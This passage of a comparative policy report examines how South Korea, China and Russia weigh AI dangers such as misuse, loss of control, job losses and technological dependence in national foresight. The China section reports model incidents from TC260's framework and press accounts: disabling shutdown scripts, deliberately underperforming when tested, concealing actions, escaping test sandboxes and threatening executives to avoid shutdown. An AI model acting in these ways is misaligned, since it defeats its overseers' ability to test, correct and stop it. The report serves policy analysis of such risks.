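A planner can't tell from the word "risk" what to prepare for, and most of the other top-ranked words name countries, companies or methods. Words for specific dangers rank lower. In the first forecast, "misuse" was 20th by weighted degree and missed the top 20 on the other two measures. In the second, "terror" was 10th, "exploitation" 13th, "weapon" 17th and "cyber security" 20th, but only on the eigenvector measure. These words appeared in few articles, but next to prominent terms. By the fifth forecast, cybersecurity had risen to just behind the top two terms, "AISI" and "Anthropic". One of the scenarios now describes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons bringing AI safety into national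 security policy.

Deliberate misuse has therefore risen further in the rankings than any other danger. This fits an interview in Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, in which the institute's head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that safety institutes were turning from theoretical threats posed by the underlying models to security risks such as malicious use. The rankings are not independent support for Kim's account, because the same institute chooses the news behind them.

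Loss of control does not appear among the top 20 words on any measure in the first two forecasts, or among the leading words that Korea AISI announced for the other three. Jang and colleagues mention it once in the first forecast, in a list of risks from language models that also includes misinformation. The network could have included "loss of control" as a keyword, because it includes the phrases "frontier AI" and "responsible AI".

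The fourth forecast comes closest to addressing loss of control, with a scenario about the long-term behaviour of autonomous AI systems and the changing risks of running them. That description could cover an agent that resists being switched off, but also one that deletes the wrong files and stops when told to. On the priority scale, the forecasts prioritise misuse and mention loss of control, though the fourth is on the border between mentioning and examining it. They only mention economic disruption, and neither top-20 table contains a word for jobs or wages.

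Korea AISI pays more attention to loss of control in its other work than in its quarterly forecasts, so officials who read only the forecasts would get a misleading idea of what the institute's experts work on. In March 2026 it released an official Korean edition of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which covers loss of control. One of the institute's staff, Shinyuk Kang, contributed to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which covers how to assess the risk of losing control.

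### Jobs, unequal access and safety in two other outlooks

The science ministry has also set up the Science and Technology–AI Future Strategy Council, a group of 17 experts from outside government, to consider how AI affects society. The council first met on 13 May 2026. Digital Today (2026) reported that it will meet every quarter and publish its research as a "Future Agenda Series". Matters that need several ministries will go to a meeting of science and technology ministers, so the council's work can reach decision-makers more directly than the safety forecasts can.

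The speakers at the first meeting did not expect AI to replace people entirely. Kim Joo-ho, a professor at the technical university KAIST, recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Kim said AI had instead expanded what doctors could diagnose. One wrong forecast about one profession is weak evidence about employment in general, especially now that AI agents are starting to take on whole tasks.

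Kim was more worried about skills. Experienced workers may lose theirs as they use AI more, and beginners may never acquire them. Kim asked for a national system to measure this loss and the gaps in how well people use AI, so that the gaps do not become permanent. The concern resembles the one in Japan's scenarios about dependence on AI, but Kim's remedy is easier to budget for. The council thus examined economic disruption mainly as lost skills and unequal use of AI. Digital Today's account of the meeting includes no discussion of misuse or loss of control.

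The National Information Society Agency (NIA), which promotes the use of digital technology, looks only a year ahead. It drew its 12 trends for 2026 from other institutions' outlooks, and Digital Today reproduced the list. Two trends are about competition, one over AI infrastructure and one over technological sovereignty, which NIA calls the key to winning. Only one trend is devoted to a danger, "smarter AI attacks", and it focuses on the security technology that will counter them. NIA presents agents that work by themselves as a gain from automation. None of the 12 trends is about jobs or unequal access.

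### Does dividing the work serve South Korea well?

Specialists can follow a danger that changes too fast for a five-yearly survey. Jang and colleagues identified AI agents as a major new area for safety in November 2025. By May 2026 one scenario was about agents, and by September another described companies competing to make them safe. By then KISTEP had only just finished the first year of its round. Adding the subject to a general survey would not guarantee it much weight either, as Japan's Delphi shows with its single topic on the singularity.

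The forecasts have been less useful as a warning. The OECD's *South Korea Holds Emergency Meetings Over AI Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a page in its monitor of AI incidents, reports that the government called in technology firms and security experts in April 2026 because it feared that attackers could misuse new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that find weaknesses in software. Asia Economy's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) reports that the ministry and the head of Korea AISI met Anthropic in May to discuss its Mythos model. "Mythos" first entered the top rankings in the September forecast, almost five months after the emergency meetings. Because the forecasts count the previous quarter's news, they will usually appear after officials have started handling a crisis, although they may help officials see how one crisis relates to others.

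It is harder to establish whether the long-range plans have drawn on the forecasts. The Sixth Science and Technology Basic Plan runs from 2026 to 2030, overlapping with a fifth plan that was meant to last until 2027. Korea AISI had published four forecasts by the time KISTEP's *News & Event* (2026) reported a public hearing on the sixth plan in June. Quantum Computing Report, a trade newsletter, summarised the final plan on 1 July. The government promises more than 200 trillion won of public research money over five years, with 60 trillion for ten strategic fields. It wants the country to have its own AI models by 2027 and 260,000 graphics processors. The summary contains no item on AI safety, though a newsletter about quantum computing might well leave one out. It therefore provides no evidence that the forecasts shaped the plan.

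The government's other AI plans are similar. The National AI Strategy Committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has 12 strategic fields, and none is named after safety. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026) treats AI as a research tool. It aims to raise Korea's share of the most-cited 1% of papers from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2030.

The national programme does include some safety work. In August 2025, President Lee Jae-myung's government set itself tasks that include developing technology to prevent the misuse of AI and building defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026). The first forecast appeared that same month, so it is unlikely to be the source of either task. The science ministry's work plan for 2026 also includes developing artificial general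 intelligence and specialised "superintelligence". The agency's account does not link that goal to research on keeping such systems under control.

The original AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, influenced the forecasts and cannot have been shaped by them. Kim Myuhng-joo was already doing follow-up work on the Act in January 2025, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*, seven months before the first forecast. Article 12, which Korea AISI quotes in its presentation, provides for the safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. Another article requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce the risks. The Act therefore makes AI safety in general a priority, but it does not single out loss of control as a research programme could. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic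 Act* notes that the institute already existed when the bill was signed, but the AI policy centre that the Act also calls for did not yet exist.

AI safety research needs the Basic Plan even though the institute has its own money. Kim told Yoo that the institute's funding would rise sharply in 2026 and that it would use the increase to expand testing. But testing finished models is different from researching how to build models that stay under control. That research takes years of work at universities and laboratories, and the Basic Plan guides the money that pays for it.

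The forecasts give planners little help in deciding which research to fund. Jang and colleagues recommend common definitions of risk, shared incident reports and cheap testing kits. These are sensible proposals for diplomats and regulators, but they do not give a budget official a list of unsolved research problems or an estimate of what solving one might cost. The forecasts also leave out Korean developments, so they cannot show which problems the country's own laboratories are well placed to work on.

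On this evidence, separating general foresight from the AI safety forecast serves South Korea reasonably well for following risks but poorly for deciding what research to fund. Connecting the two would not be hard, since one minister is responsible for both the Basic Plan and the safety institute. KDI, the state's economic institute, helped organise a discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* in Seoul on 15 May 2026 (KDI, *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held*, 2026). KISTEP's forum on the megatrends took place there six days later. KISTEP can still take up loss of control in the remaining years of its seventh round, or in a technology impact assessment. The government was also consulting on its next long-term research investment strategy in August 2026, after the Basic Plan was complete.

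## China: rapid adoption of AI alongside official warnings about losing control of it

China's government wants AI agents and devices in almost every part of society by 2030. Its regulators also warn, in safety guidance and speeches, that advanced AI could escape human control. Japan's latest survey and South Korea's safety forecasts barely mention this danger. China also runs national foresight exercises, but their method gives experts little opportunity to report their fears.

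### Foresight that selects technologies

The Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), a research institute under the science ministry, runs the national technology foresight. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the state, does its own long-range studies. It studied the period to 2035 with the National Natural Science Foundation and has since looked ahead to 2040.

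In November 2025, a CASTED researcher described the institute's four-stage method to a foresight conference (Yuan, 2025, *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight*). Analysts first study social trends and the country's future needs. They then list technologies for experts to assess in a two-round Delphi survey, narrow the list to a critical group, and pass the results to planners and investors.

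The questionnaire has 14 items. Experts rate a technology's importance, China's distance from the leading countries, and the likely effect on industry, the environment, quality of life and international competitiveness. They also estimate when it will reach the market and whether China will hold the intellectual property. No item covers the harm the technology could do, although experts can add comments.

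CASTED then looks for technologies that matter to the economy and national security, have uses in many industries and can meet market demand within five to ten years. A method for keeping control of future AI systems would do badly on the market demand criterion, even if experts thought it vital. Yuan also describes foresight as a way to set priorities that "reflect the will of the state", and says one of its benefits is less resistance to new technology. Organisers who want to reduce that resistance may well see fear of a technology as an obstacle to remove.

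Yuan wants foresight studies to make more use of AI. It can search patents and papers for fields that are starting to converge, estimate demand from social media and simulate shocks such as supply chain disruptions. In Yuan's "intelligence-expert" system, AI would help set a study's scope and find weak signals, including signs of possible threats. Yuan still considers experts essential and finds it almost unimaginable to judge new technologies by quantitative methods alone.

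The talk's warnings about AI concern its use in foresight. Noise in large data sets can hide the useful signals, and the work needs money and scarce skills. Researchers may also be unable to explain how an algorithm reached its result, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision based on it.

CASTED supplies the government with lists of key technologies and advice on major projects, and publishes research reports. Yuan gives no scores for individual AI topics, and grading CASTED or the engineering academy on the priority scale would require their full results. CASTED's questionnaire would record a fear of AI only if an expert volunteered it.

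### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It wants the adoption rate for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 it expects China to have entered a new stage as an intelligent economy and society. The 2027 and 2030 targets include agents, the kind of AI whose behaviour Chinese regulators now worry about most.

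The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, takes AI Plus further. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The technology analyst Paul Triolo says the plan organises a broad transformation of industry around AI. The government promises large computing clusters, national collections of training data, and support for agents and robots.

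The planners are more reserved about artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, notes that they only encourage the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention the subject. Costigan takes this to mean that Beijing thinks such systems are worth researching but doesn't want to make the country's future depend on them. None of the specialists reports a passage about AI escaping control, though they were writing about technology policy in general.

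The plan does include a general approach to danger, "trigger-based regulation", to which the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang draws attention. Under this approach, the state lets a new industry develop and intervenes quickly once concrete risks emerge. Zhang thinks China has taken a similar line on generative AI. For most harms, this is a reasonable way to avoid premature rules. If a chatbot gives bad advice about loans, regulators can fine the company and write a better rule. But in a loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop the system, so regulation triggered by that event may come too late to help. The approach suits this danger only if officials act on smaller incidents first.

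The plan deals much more firmly with technological dependence, which it treats as a priority. The government wants a "self-reliant and controllable" range of hardware and software, and it backs the aim with money. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips.

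### Lost jobs and AI children

Officials and advisers discuss the social drawbacks of AI Plus quite openly. In October 2025, several of them wrote about the programme in the official journal *E-Government*. They expect AI to change family life as well as manufacturing, according to *China AI plan offers hope for robot companions and kids by 2035*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star.

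He Zhe, a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, predicts that AI will become a producer alongside humans rather than just a tool. Robot butlers, AI companions and AI children may become common at home, while marriage and birth rates continue to fall. He Zhe also says people might instead value human relationships more because machines are everywhere. The dangers He Zhe lists include mass unemployment, severe social polarisation, the erosion of family ethics, disputes over who is liable for an autonomous system, and systemic risks when governments rely on AI.

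Wang Xiang of Fudan University warned that the state itself could misuse AI, not only criminals or foreign enemies. Official plans seldom discuss this danger at length. AI in government could create a "digital panopticon" in which citizens are constantly watched. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor, does not expect any of these risks to slow AI down in China. Zhao says the government has shifted its focus from preventing harm from new technology to promoting its use.

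Economists have been blunter about jobs. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, collects their comments. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says that the benefits of technological progress do not trickle down to employment, and points to the workers whom industrial robots have already displaced. Nie Huihua of Renmin University argues that AI benefits business owners but not workers. Li Tao of Beijing Normal University wants an "employment-first" strategy with better unemployment insurance and pensions. Fu doubts that the leadership will expand such support much, because Xi Jinping has criticised Western-style welfare for making people lazy.

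These are experts' opinions, some of them published in an official journal, and none commits the government to anything. The safety guidance from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, carries more weight. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare its first two versions. In 2024 the committee referred only vaguely to AI changing attitudes to employment, childbearing and education and so challenging the "traditional social order", a phrase that presents changes in work and family life as a problem of public order. In 2025 it addressed economic disruption, warning of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor", and added that people who rely on AI may lose their ability to learn and create independently.

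### Loss of control in official texts, from 2017 to 2026

The State Council's 2017 plan for a new generation of AI called for development that is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). Xi used the same three adjectives nine years later. These adjectives set a general aim but do not specify what people might lose control of or how they might lose it.

In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes the quotation. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI chose statements that show a Chinese interest in cooperation, so its list is useful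 for the wording of each statement but cannot show how typical they are.

In September 2024 TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the framework contained the first explicit Chinese scenario for losing control of AI. The committee did not rule out that AI could one day obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this first version as closer to a declaration of goals and principles than to a working guide.

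TC260's second version followed on 15 September 2025 with a more abrupt scenario, in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The committee also added a principle on trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control". It asked developers to build in human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control", in the translation that Sheehan and Singer quote. According to The Straits Times, the cyberspace regulator later published an expert's interpretation on its website, which said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

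In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. The agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws, and want users to have final authority over an agent's decisions. Operational loss of control is a much more ordinary danger than a power-seeking superintelligence, and engineers can start work on it now.

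Xi himself raised the subject on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told delegates that as AI advances, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控). He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, commenting on the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, a second collection of specialists' views, knows of no earlier occasion when Xi spoke specifically of losing control of AI. In January, though, Xi had given the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, a similar warning about new technologies as a whole.

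TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. The committee gives first priority to developing AI and sets out five principles, the last of which is again to prevent loss of control. Part of that principle repeats word for word Xi's July sentence on laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response. In a new warning in the preface, the committee says AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed what people can foresee and manage.

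The new version also adds reported incidents to what had been speculation. TC260 cites industry reports that some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. The reports also describe models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real systems. The shutdown incidents expose a weakness in the second version's remedies, since a one-click switch is of little use if the system can rewrite the software behind it.

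TC260 classes these incidents as "inherent" risks, alongside false answers and poor resistance to attack. It mentions escape from human control separately, among the "derivative" risks that arise as AI changes society. The committee thus treats a model's failure to follow instructions as a present technical fault and a general escape as something that may happen later. The distinction is sensible, but the two risks are connected, because disabling a shutdown script in a test is a small-scale version of what a runaway system would do.

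Loss of control is a priority in the third version, which has a principle devoted to it and an appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of agents. Misuse has its own chapters and is at least examined. TC260 warns that AI lets unskilled attackers mount complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. It also describes a case between misuse and loss of control, in which an agent with a legitimate task decides by itself to attack a computer system to complete that task.

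### What the Chinese terms cover

The usual Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, is an everyday word that can also describe a car, a person's temper, prices or a crowd. Its counterpart 可控, "controllable", is just as broad. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Readers who know only the English translations may therefore see fears of runaway AI where the writer meant something else.

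| Phrase | Translation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 可控 | controllable | AI that obeys its users, resists attack or stays within political limits |
| 自主可控 | self-reliant and controllable | Chips and software that foreign governments cannot cut off |
| 失控 | loss of control | Anything from a faulty robot to runaway AI or social disorder |
| 智能体行为失控 | loss of control over agents' behaviour | An AI agent that acts outside its instructions |
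| 脱离人类控制 | escape from human control | AI that people can no longer direct |

The last two phrases come from the third framework and are fairly clear. TC260 also writes of a single robot in a warehouse or drone swarm going out of control (失控) and setting off a chain of accidents. The second version applied the phrase to knowledge as well, in a passage quoted by China Daily on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That passage is about terrorists who could learn from an AI model how to make such weapons, which this comparison defines as misuse. A search for "loss of control" would wrongly count it as a warning about runaway AI.

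It is less clear what Xi means by the word. Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave, and that Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks also hints at concern about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal described human control as including the preservation of people's judgement and power in an age of AI, which is closer to NISTEP's worry about dependence. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's aims match those of the people it serves.

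In China's official warnings, "losing control" of AI also refers to political order, even where the text is about machines. Sheehan and Singer observe that if AI escaped human control, it would also escape the party's. This gives a one-party state an extra reason to fear such a system, and also to describe other problems as a loss of control. A censor would consider a model that generates banned political content out of control, even though it may have done exactly what its user asked.

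### Real concern, or diplomacy and domestic control

The best evidence that officials are concerned, and not just trying to impress foreigners, is that they keep turning the warnings into work on technical standards. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and regulators have since put some of them into effect, on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

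The frameworks have no legal force, but companies cannot safely ignore them. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told the state broadcaster in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the third version to assess the companies they supervise. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Sector regulators may still weaken the guidance in the process, because TC260 leaves it to them to adapt the grades. In the articles on AI Plus, Li Chongzhao, a professor in Yunnan, warned that separate ministries, such as those for health and industry, could produce conflicting rules.

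Testing is less developed. In CNR's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official of the cyberspace regulator, says in the same report that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden back doors and weak safeguards still has to be built up. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

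Chinese companies now also have their own reasons for concern. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek, in a paper co-written by its chief executive, warns that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the isolated environment where researchers were testing its hacking skills. Such reports give regulators good reason to write about agents that escape, whether or not anyone abroad is reading.

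One argument for reading the warnings as diplomacy is their timing. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, recalls that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind. As China nears the frontier and seeks customers and influence abroad, it gains from showing that it shares other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Xi immediately followed his sentence on human control with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American restrictions. TC260 makes the same complaint in its third framework, which lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk.

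Beijing has also been selective about whose warnings it accepts. Thorbecke reports that it dismissed some American ones as "fearmongering", seeing calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing frontier development worldwide in September 2026, the analyst Lian Jye Su told The News International (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. A government can believe that AI may escape control and still suspect that a slowdown proposed by a rival would leave the rival ahead, so these objections are not strong evidence that Beijing's own warnings are insincere.

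Thorbecke also infers from the English edition of the third framework that TC260 was aiming at Western readers. But the committee also published official English translations of the first two versions, and Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second version was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 had released that version during China's cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. At the UN, China instead presented an initiative on spreading the use of AI.

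Domestic control explains what China enforces better than diplomacy does. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in the second framework and point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of the binding rules so far. Many safety measures would also serve that purpose. If officials can trace, interrupt and shut down any agent, they can stop one that is attacking a power station and one that is helping people organise a protest. The measures might still protect well against runaway AI, but their existence does not prove which purpose came first.

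Some experts in China doubt that AI is powerful enough to justify the alarm, which complicates both readings. Fu quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, who said in April 2025 that there was a "significant gap" before large models could serve as real production tools. Five months later the same regulator guided a framework that warned of a sudden leap in intelligence. The agency could evidently issue such warnings without everyone there thinking the danger was close. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. AI has advanced a great deal since these remarks, so they carry less weight now.

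Other sceptics think AI is both powerful and dangerous. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has spoken of "existential risks" and cited a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being switched off. According to MIRI, Yao helps to lead China's AI safety institute. Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, responded to the same debate by suggesting that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

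AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese policy and research, provides the most direct evidence about priorities. It summarises a comprehensive safety report by a major state-affiliated think tank, whose researchers accept that artificial general intelligence could escape control but rank this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because they think it unlikely in the near term. They put their practical effort into misuse, which they could already measure. They tested AI coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

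The concern about agents that disobey or exceed their limits looks genuine. Diplomacy can explain Xi's remarks on human control at an international conference, but hardly the pages of advice on an agent's permissions, memory and tools. There is less evidence of concern about AI escaping human control more generally. Officials have warned of the danger in writing and called for vigilance, and some of China's leading scientists take it seriously, but the think tank's ranking suggests that it has had little influence on policy so far. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That belief would explain how the government can want agents almost everywhere by 2030 while warning that they may become hard to control.

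Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati notes reports of possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open models, but cannot tell whether the limits reflect worries about safety or about leaking technology. A decision to hold back a leading Chinese model because it resisted shutdown in a test would be easier to interpret, because the government would be giving up some of the rapid adoption it wants.

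## Russia: dependence on foreign AI as the leading danger

In Russia's long-range plans, the main danger connected with AI is that other countries will deny Russia the chips, models and services it needs. Chinese planners share this worry, but Chinese regulators also warn in writing that AI could escape human control, which Russian leaders have barely discussed. Russian researchers do work on AI safety. A foresight study by HSE University in Moscow included it in a list of research priorities, and the government decided to use that list when choosing which AI research centres to fund.

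### Four planning documents

The Forecast of Scientific and Technological Development to 2030 is Russia's nearest equivalent to Japan's national survey. It followed a forecast to 2025, for which experts assessed Russia's position in world science and looked for fields where support would make the economy more competitive (Sokolov 2009, *Долгосрочный прогноз научно-технологического развития России до 2025 года*). The government approved the 2030 forecast in 2013. It covers seven fields, including information technology, biotechnology and energy saving, but AI is not a field of its own. No successor appears to have come out by late 2026, so Russia's official foresight for science as a whole predates the release of ChatGPT by about nine years.

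The Scientific and Technological Development Strategy, which sets overall research policy, is organised around "grand challenges", problems too complex for a government to solve just by spending more. *Стратегическое планирование научно-технологической политики в условиях растущей неопределённости* (Momotova, 2024), a critique of Russia's plans by an HSE researcher, lists these challenges, which include demographic change, pressure on the environment and food security. The February 2024 version of the strategy added a changing world order, international conflict and "hybrid" threats from abroad, which can be informational or biological as well as military. None of these challenges is about AI, though foreign disinformation made with AI would count as an informational threat.

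The Concept of Technological Development to 2030, adopted in May 2023, is about what Russia can make for itself. The government wants national control by 2030 over the reproduction of critical technologies such as microelectronics, and of widely used ones such as AI and quantum computing. "Control" here means that Russia can produce a technology without foreign permission. Neither this term nor the Chinese phrase "self-reliant and controllable" refers to people's ability to stop a machine.

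Only the National AI Strategy deals mainly with AI. President Vladimir Putin approved it in 2019 to make Russia a leading AI power, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). In February 2024 he signed about 40 pages of amendments, which TASS, the state news agency, summarised. The new text blames "unfriendly" countries for restricting Russia's access to AI and acknowledges domestic shortages of computing power, Russian AI products, skilled staff and innovative research.

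The strategy's targets for 2030 follow from this diagnosis. Sales of AI services should rise from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion, and the number of AI graduates from 3,000 a year to 15,500. The government also wants at least 80% of citizens to trust AI, up from 55%. Because this target measures public opinion, officials could meet it through advertising even if the systems became no safer.

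Point 19 of the strategy sets out safety principles, according to *AI regulation in Russia* (2024), a guide by the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky. On the priority scale, the strategy prioritises the risk of technological dependence and at least mentions safety in general. Putin's later decisions have the same emphasis. According to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), the new presidential commission is meant to improve the effectiveness of policy on developing AI and introducing it across the economy and government.

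### Momotova's criticism of the plans

Momotova thinks these documents are weak as planning tools, partly because officials write them on instruction from senior leaders. Putin asked for a new science strategy on 8 February 2024, and it was in force by 28 February. The Forecast had gone more than ten years without an update. Momotova wants planning to be a permanent process that draws on foresight, public surveys and cost estimates.

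Money is another problem. The science strategy describes the period since 2022 as one of "mobilisation" under sanctions, but Momotova found no assessment of the people, funds and technology that mobilisation would require. Russia spends about 1% of its GDP on research, which puts it 43rd in the world, while South Korea spends 5.2%. Momotova also fears that the Concept's goals will remain declarations because the document has no roadmaps and looks only to 2030. The science strategy is stronger in this respect, with fuller sections on funding and monitoring than the 2016 version.

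The strategy also states that society has united behind the country's technological goals. Momotova found no regular surveys to support this. In a 2018 study, Russian sociologists found that when people imagine the future, they think less about technology than about relations with one another and with institutions.

This criticism helps to explain why so much of the plans is about sanctions and so little about the behaviour of AI. Officials who have twenty days to write a strategy will rely on dangers they already know, because they have no time to run a survey or ask specialists what might go wrong with a technology that is still developing. Momotova calls for more frequent updates because new technological risks keep appearing, but the AI-related examples in the article, disinformation and cyberattacks, come from a World Economic Forum report, not the Russian plans.

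### How HSE University drew up a list of AI research priorities

HSE University and Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models, carried out a separate foresight study of AI from February to May 2024. It aimed to set priorities for a national AI research programme and an agenda for the country's network of AI research centres. More than 50 experts from science, business and government took part. *Identification of National Research Priorities in AI* (Sokolov, Yatskin and Maibakh, 2025), a set of slides for HSE's annual foresight conference, describes the method.

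The HSE team began by using the university's own text-mining software, iFORA, to group research articles into topics, which the team then sorted by significance and growth rate. A small, fast-growing topic may be a weak signal, while a large, stable one is a mature trend. The team also collected speeches by well-known figures in AI, including Andrew Ng, Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, and used a language model to search them for research ideas. Most of the speakers on the slide work in the United States, so the study drew many of its ideas from the American industry even though it was meant to make Russia more independent. Sokolov and colleagues remark that the Russian and global agendas in AI are very close.

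The later stages relied on people:

- interviews with business leaders, officials and scientists who had published at the top AI conferences
- a survey of leading Russian researchers with an h-index of at least 7, meaning at least seven papers that other scientists had each cited seven times or more
- workshops on groups of research tasks and on regulation, followed by a joint session
- a final survey to confirm which tasks were the most promising

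The experts judged each field by four criteria: the chance of a world-class breakthrough, demand from the economy and society, the availability of qualified people, and suitable infrastructure. None of these criteria measures how much harm the research could prevent.

The result was a hierarchy of nine areas (ten in HSE's announcement), 37 fields and 127 research tasks. For example, the area of generative models contains a field on language models, which includes a task on efficient ways to train and compress them. The team had started with eleven areas but left out applied research and the "socio-humanitarian and economic aspects" of AI. The latter would have been the natural place to cover job losses.

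The study's findings were expected to inform research funding. The team discussed early results at a session in the government's Coordination Centre, which Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko heads. According to HSE University, Deputy Economy Minister Maxim Kolesnikov told the session that the findings would form the basis of a single national research programme in AI. Participants also decided to recommend that the Russian Academy of Sciences use the findings from 2025 to choose exploratory research and assess applications.

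State support for the first group of AI research centres was due to end in 2024. Kolesnikov announced an open selection of new centres instead of an automatic extension. Applicants would have to do basic research on topics that matched the foresight results, carry out applied research for industrial partners and train scientists. Research on a danger identified in the foresight therefore has a real chance of being funded. South Korea's safety forecasts have no such link to research money.

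### Where safety stands on the list

One of the nine areas is "Safety, Trust, and Explainability", which has four fields: alignment, explainable AI, the safe development and operation of AI systems, and protection against the use of AI for hacking. Sokolov and colleagues compare the fields by innovation potential and commercial promise. They rate explainable AI as strong on both and call such fields ideal targets for funding. They consider alignment valuable for research but less immediately useful in the market. That is probably true, and it is a reason for the state to fund alignment research, since companies have less to gain from it.

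*Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a follow-up study, gives a better idea of what Russian experts mean by alignment. It was published by the AI Alliance, an industry association, and is not a government document. More than 270 researchers from 36 countries took part in its 21 sessions, held in cities from St Petersburg to Shanghai and Havana, and many contributors were foreign.

The contributors define alignment mainly as preventing harmful output, including false statements, help with crimes, information that the law bans and content that conflicts with society's values. By this definition, a model that refused to discuss a banned subject would be well aligned even if it resisted being switched off. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has set a similar standard for Russian models, which must comply with the country's laws and its "traditional spiritual and moral values".

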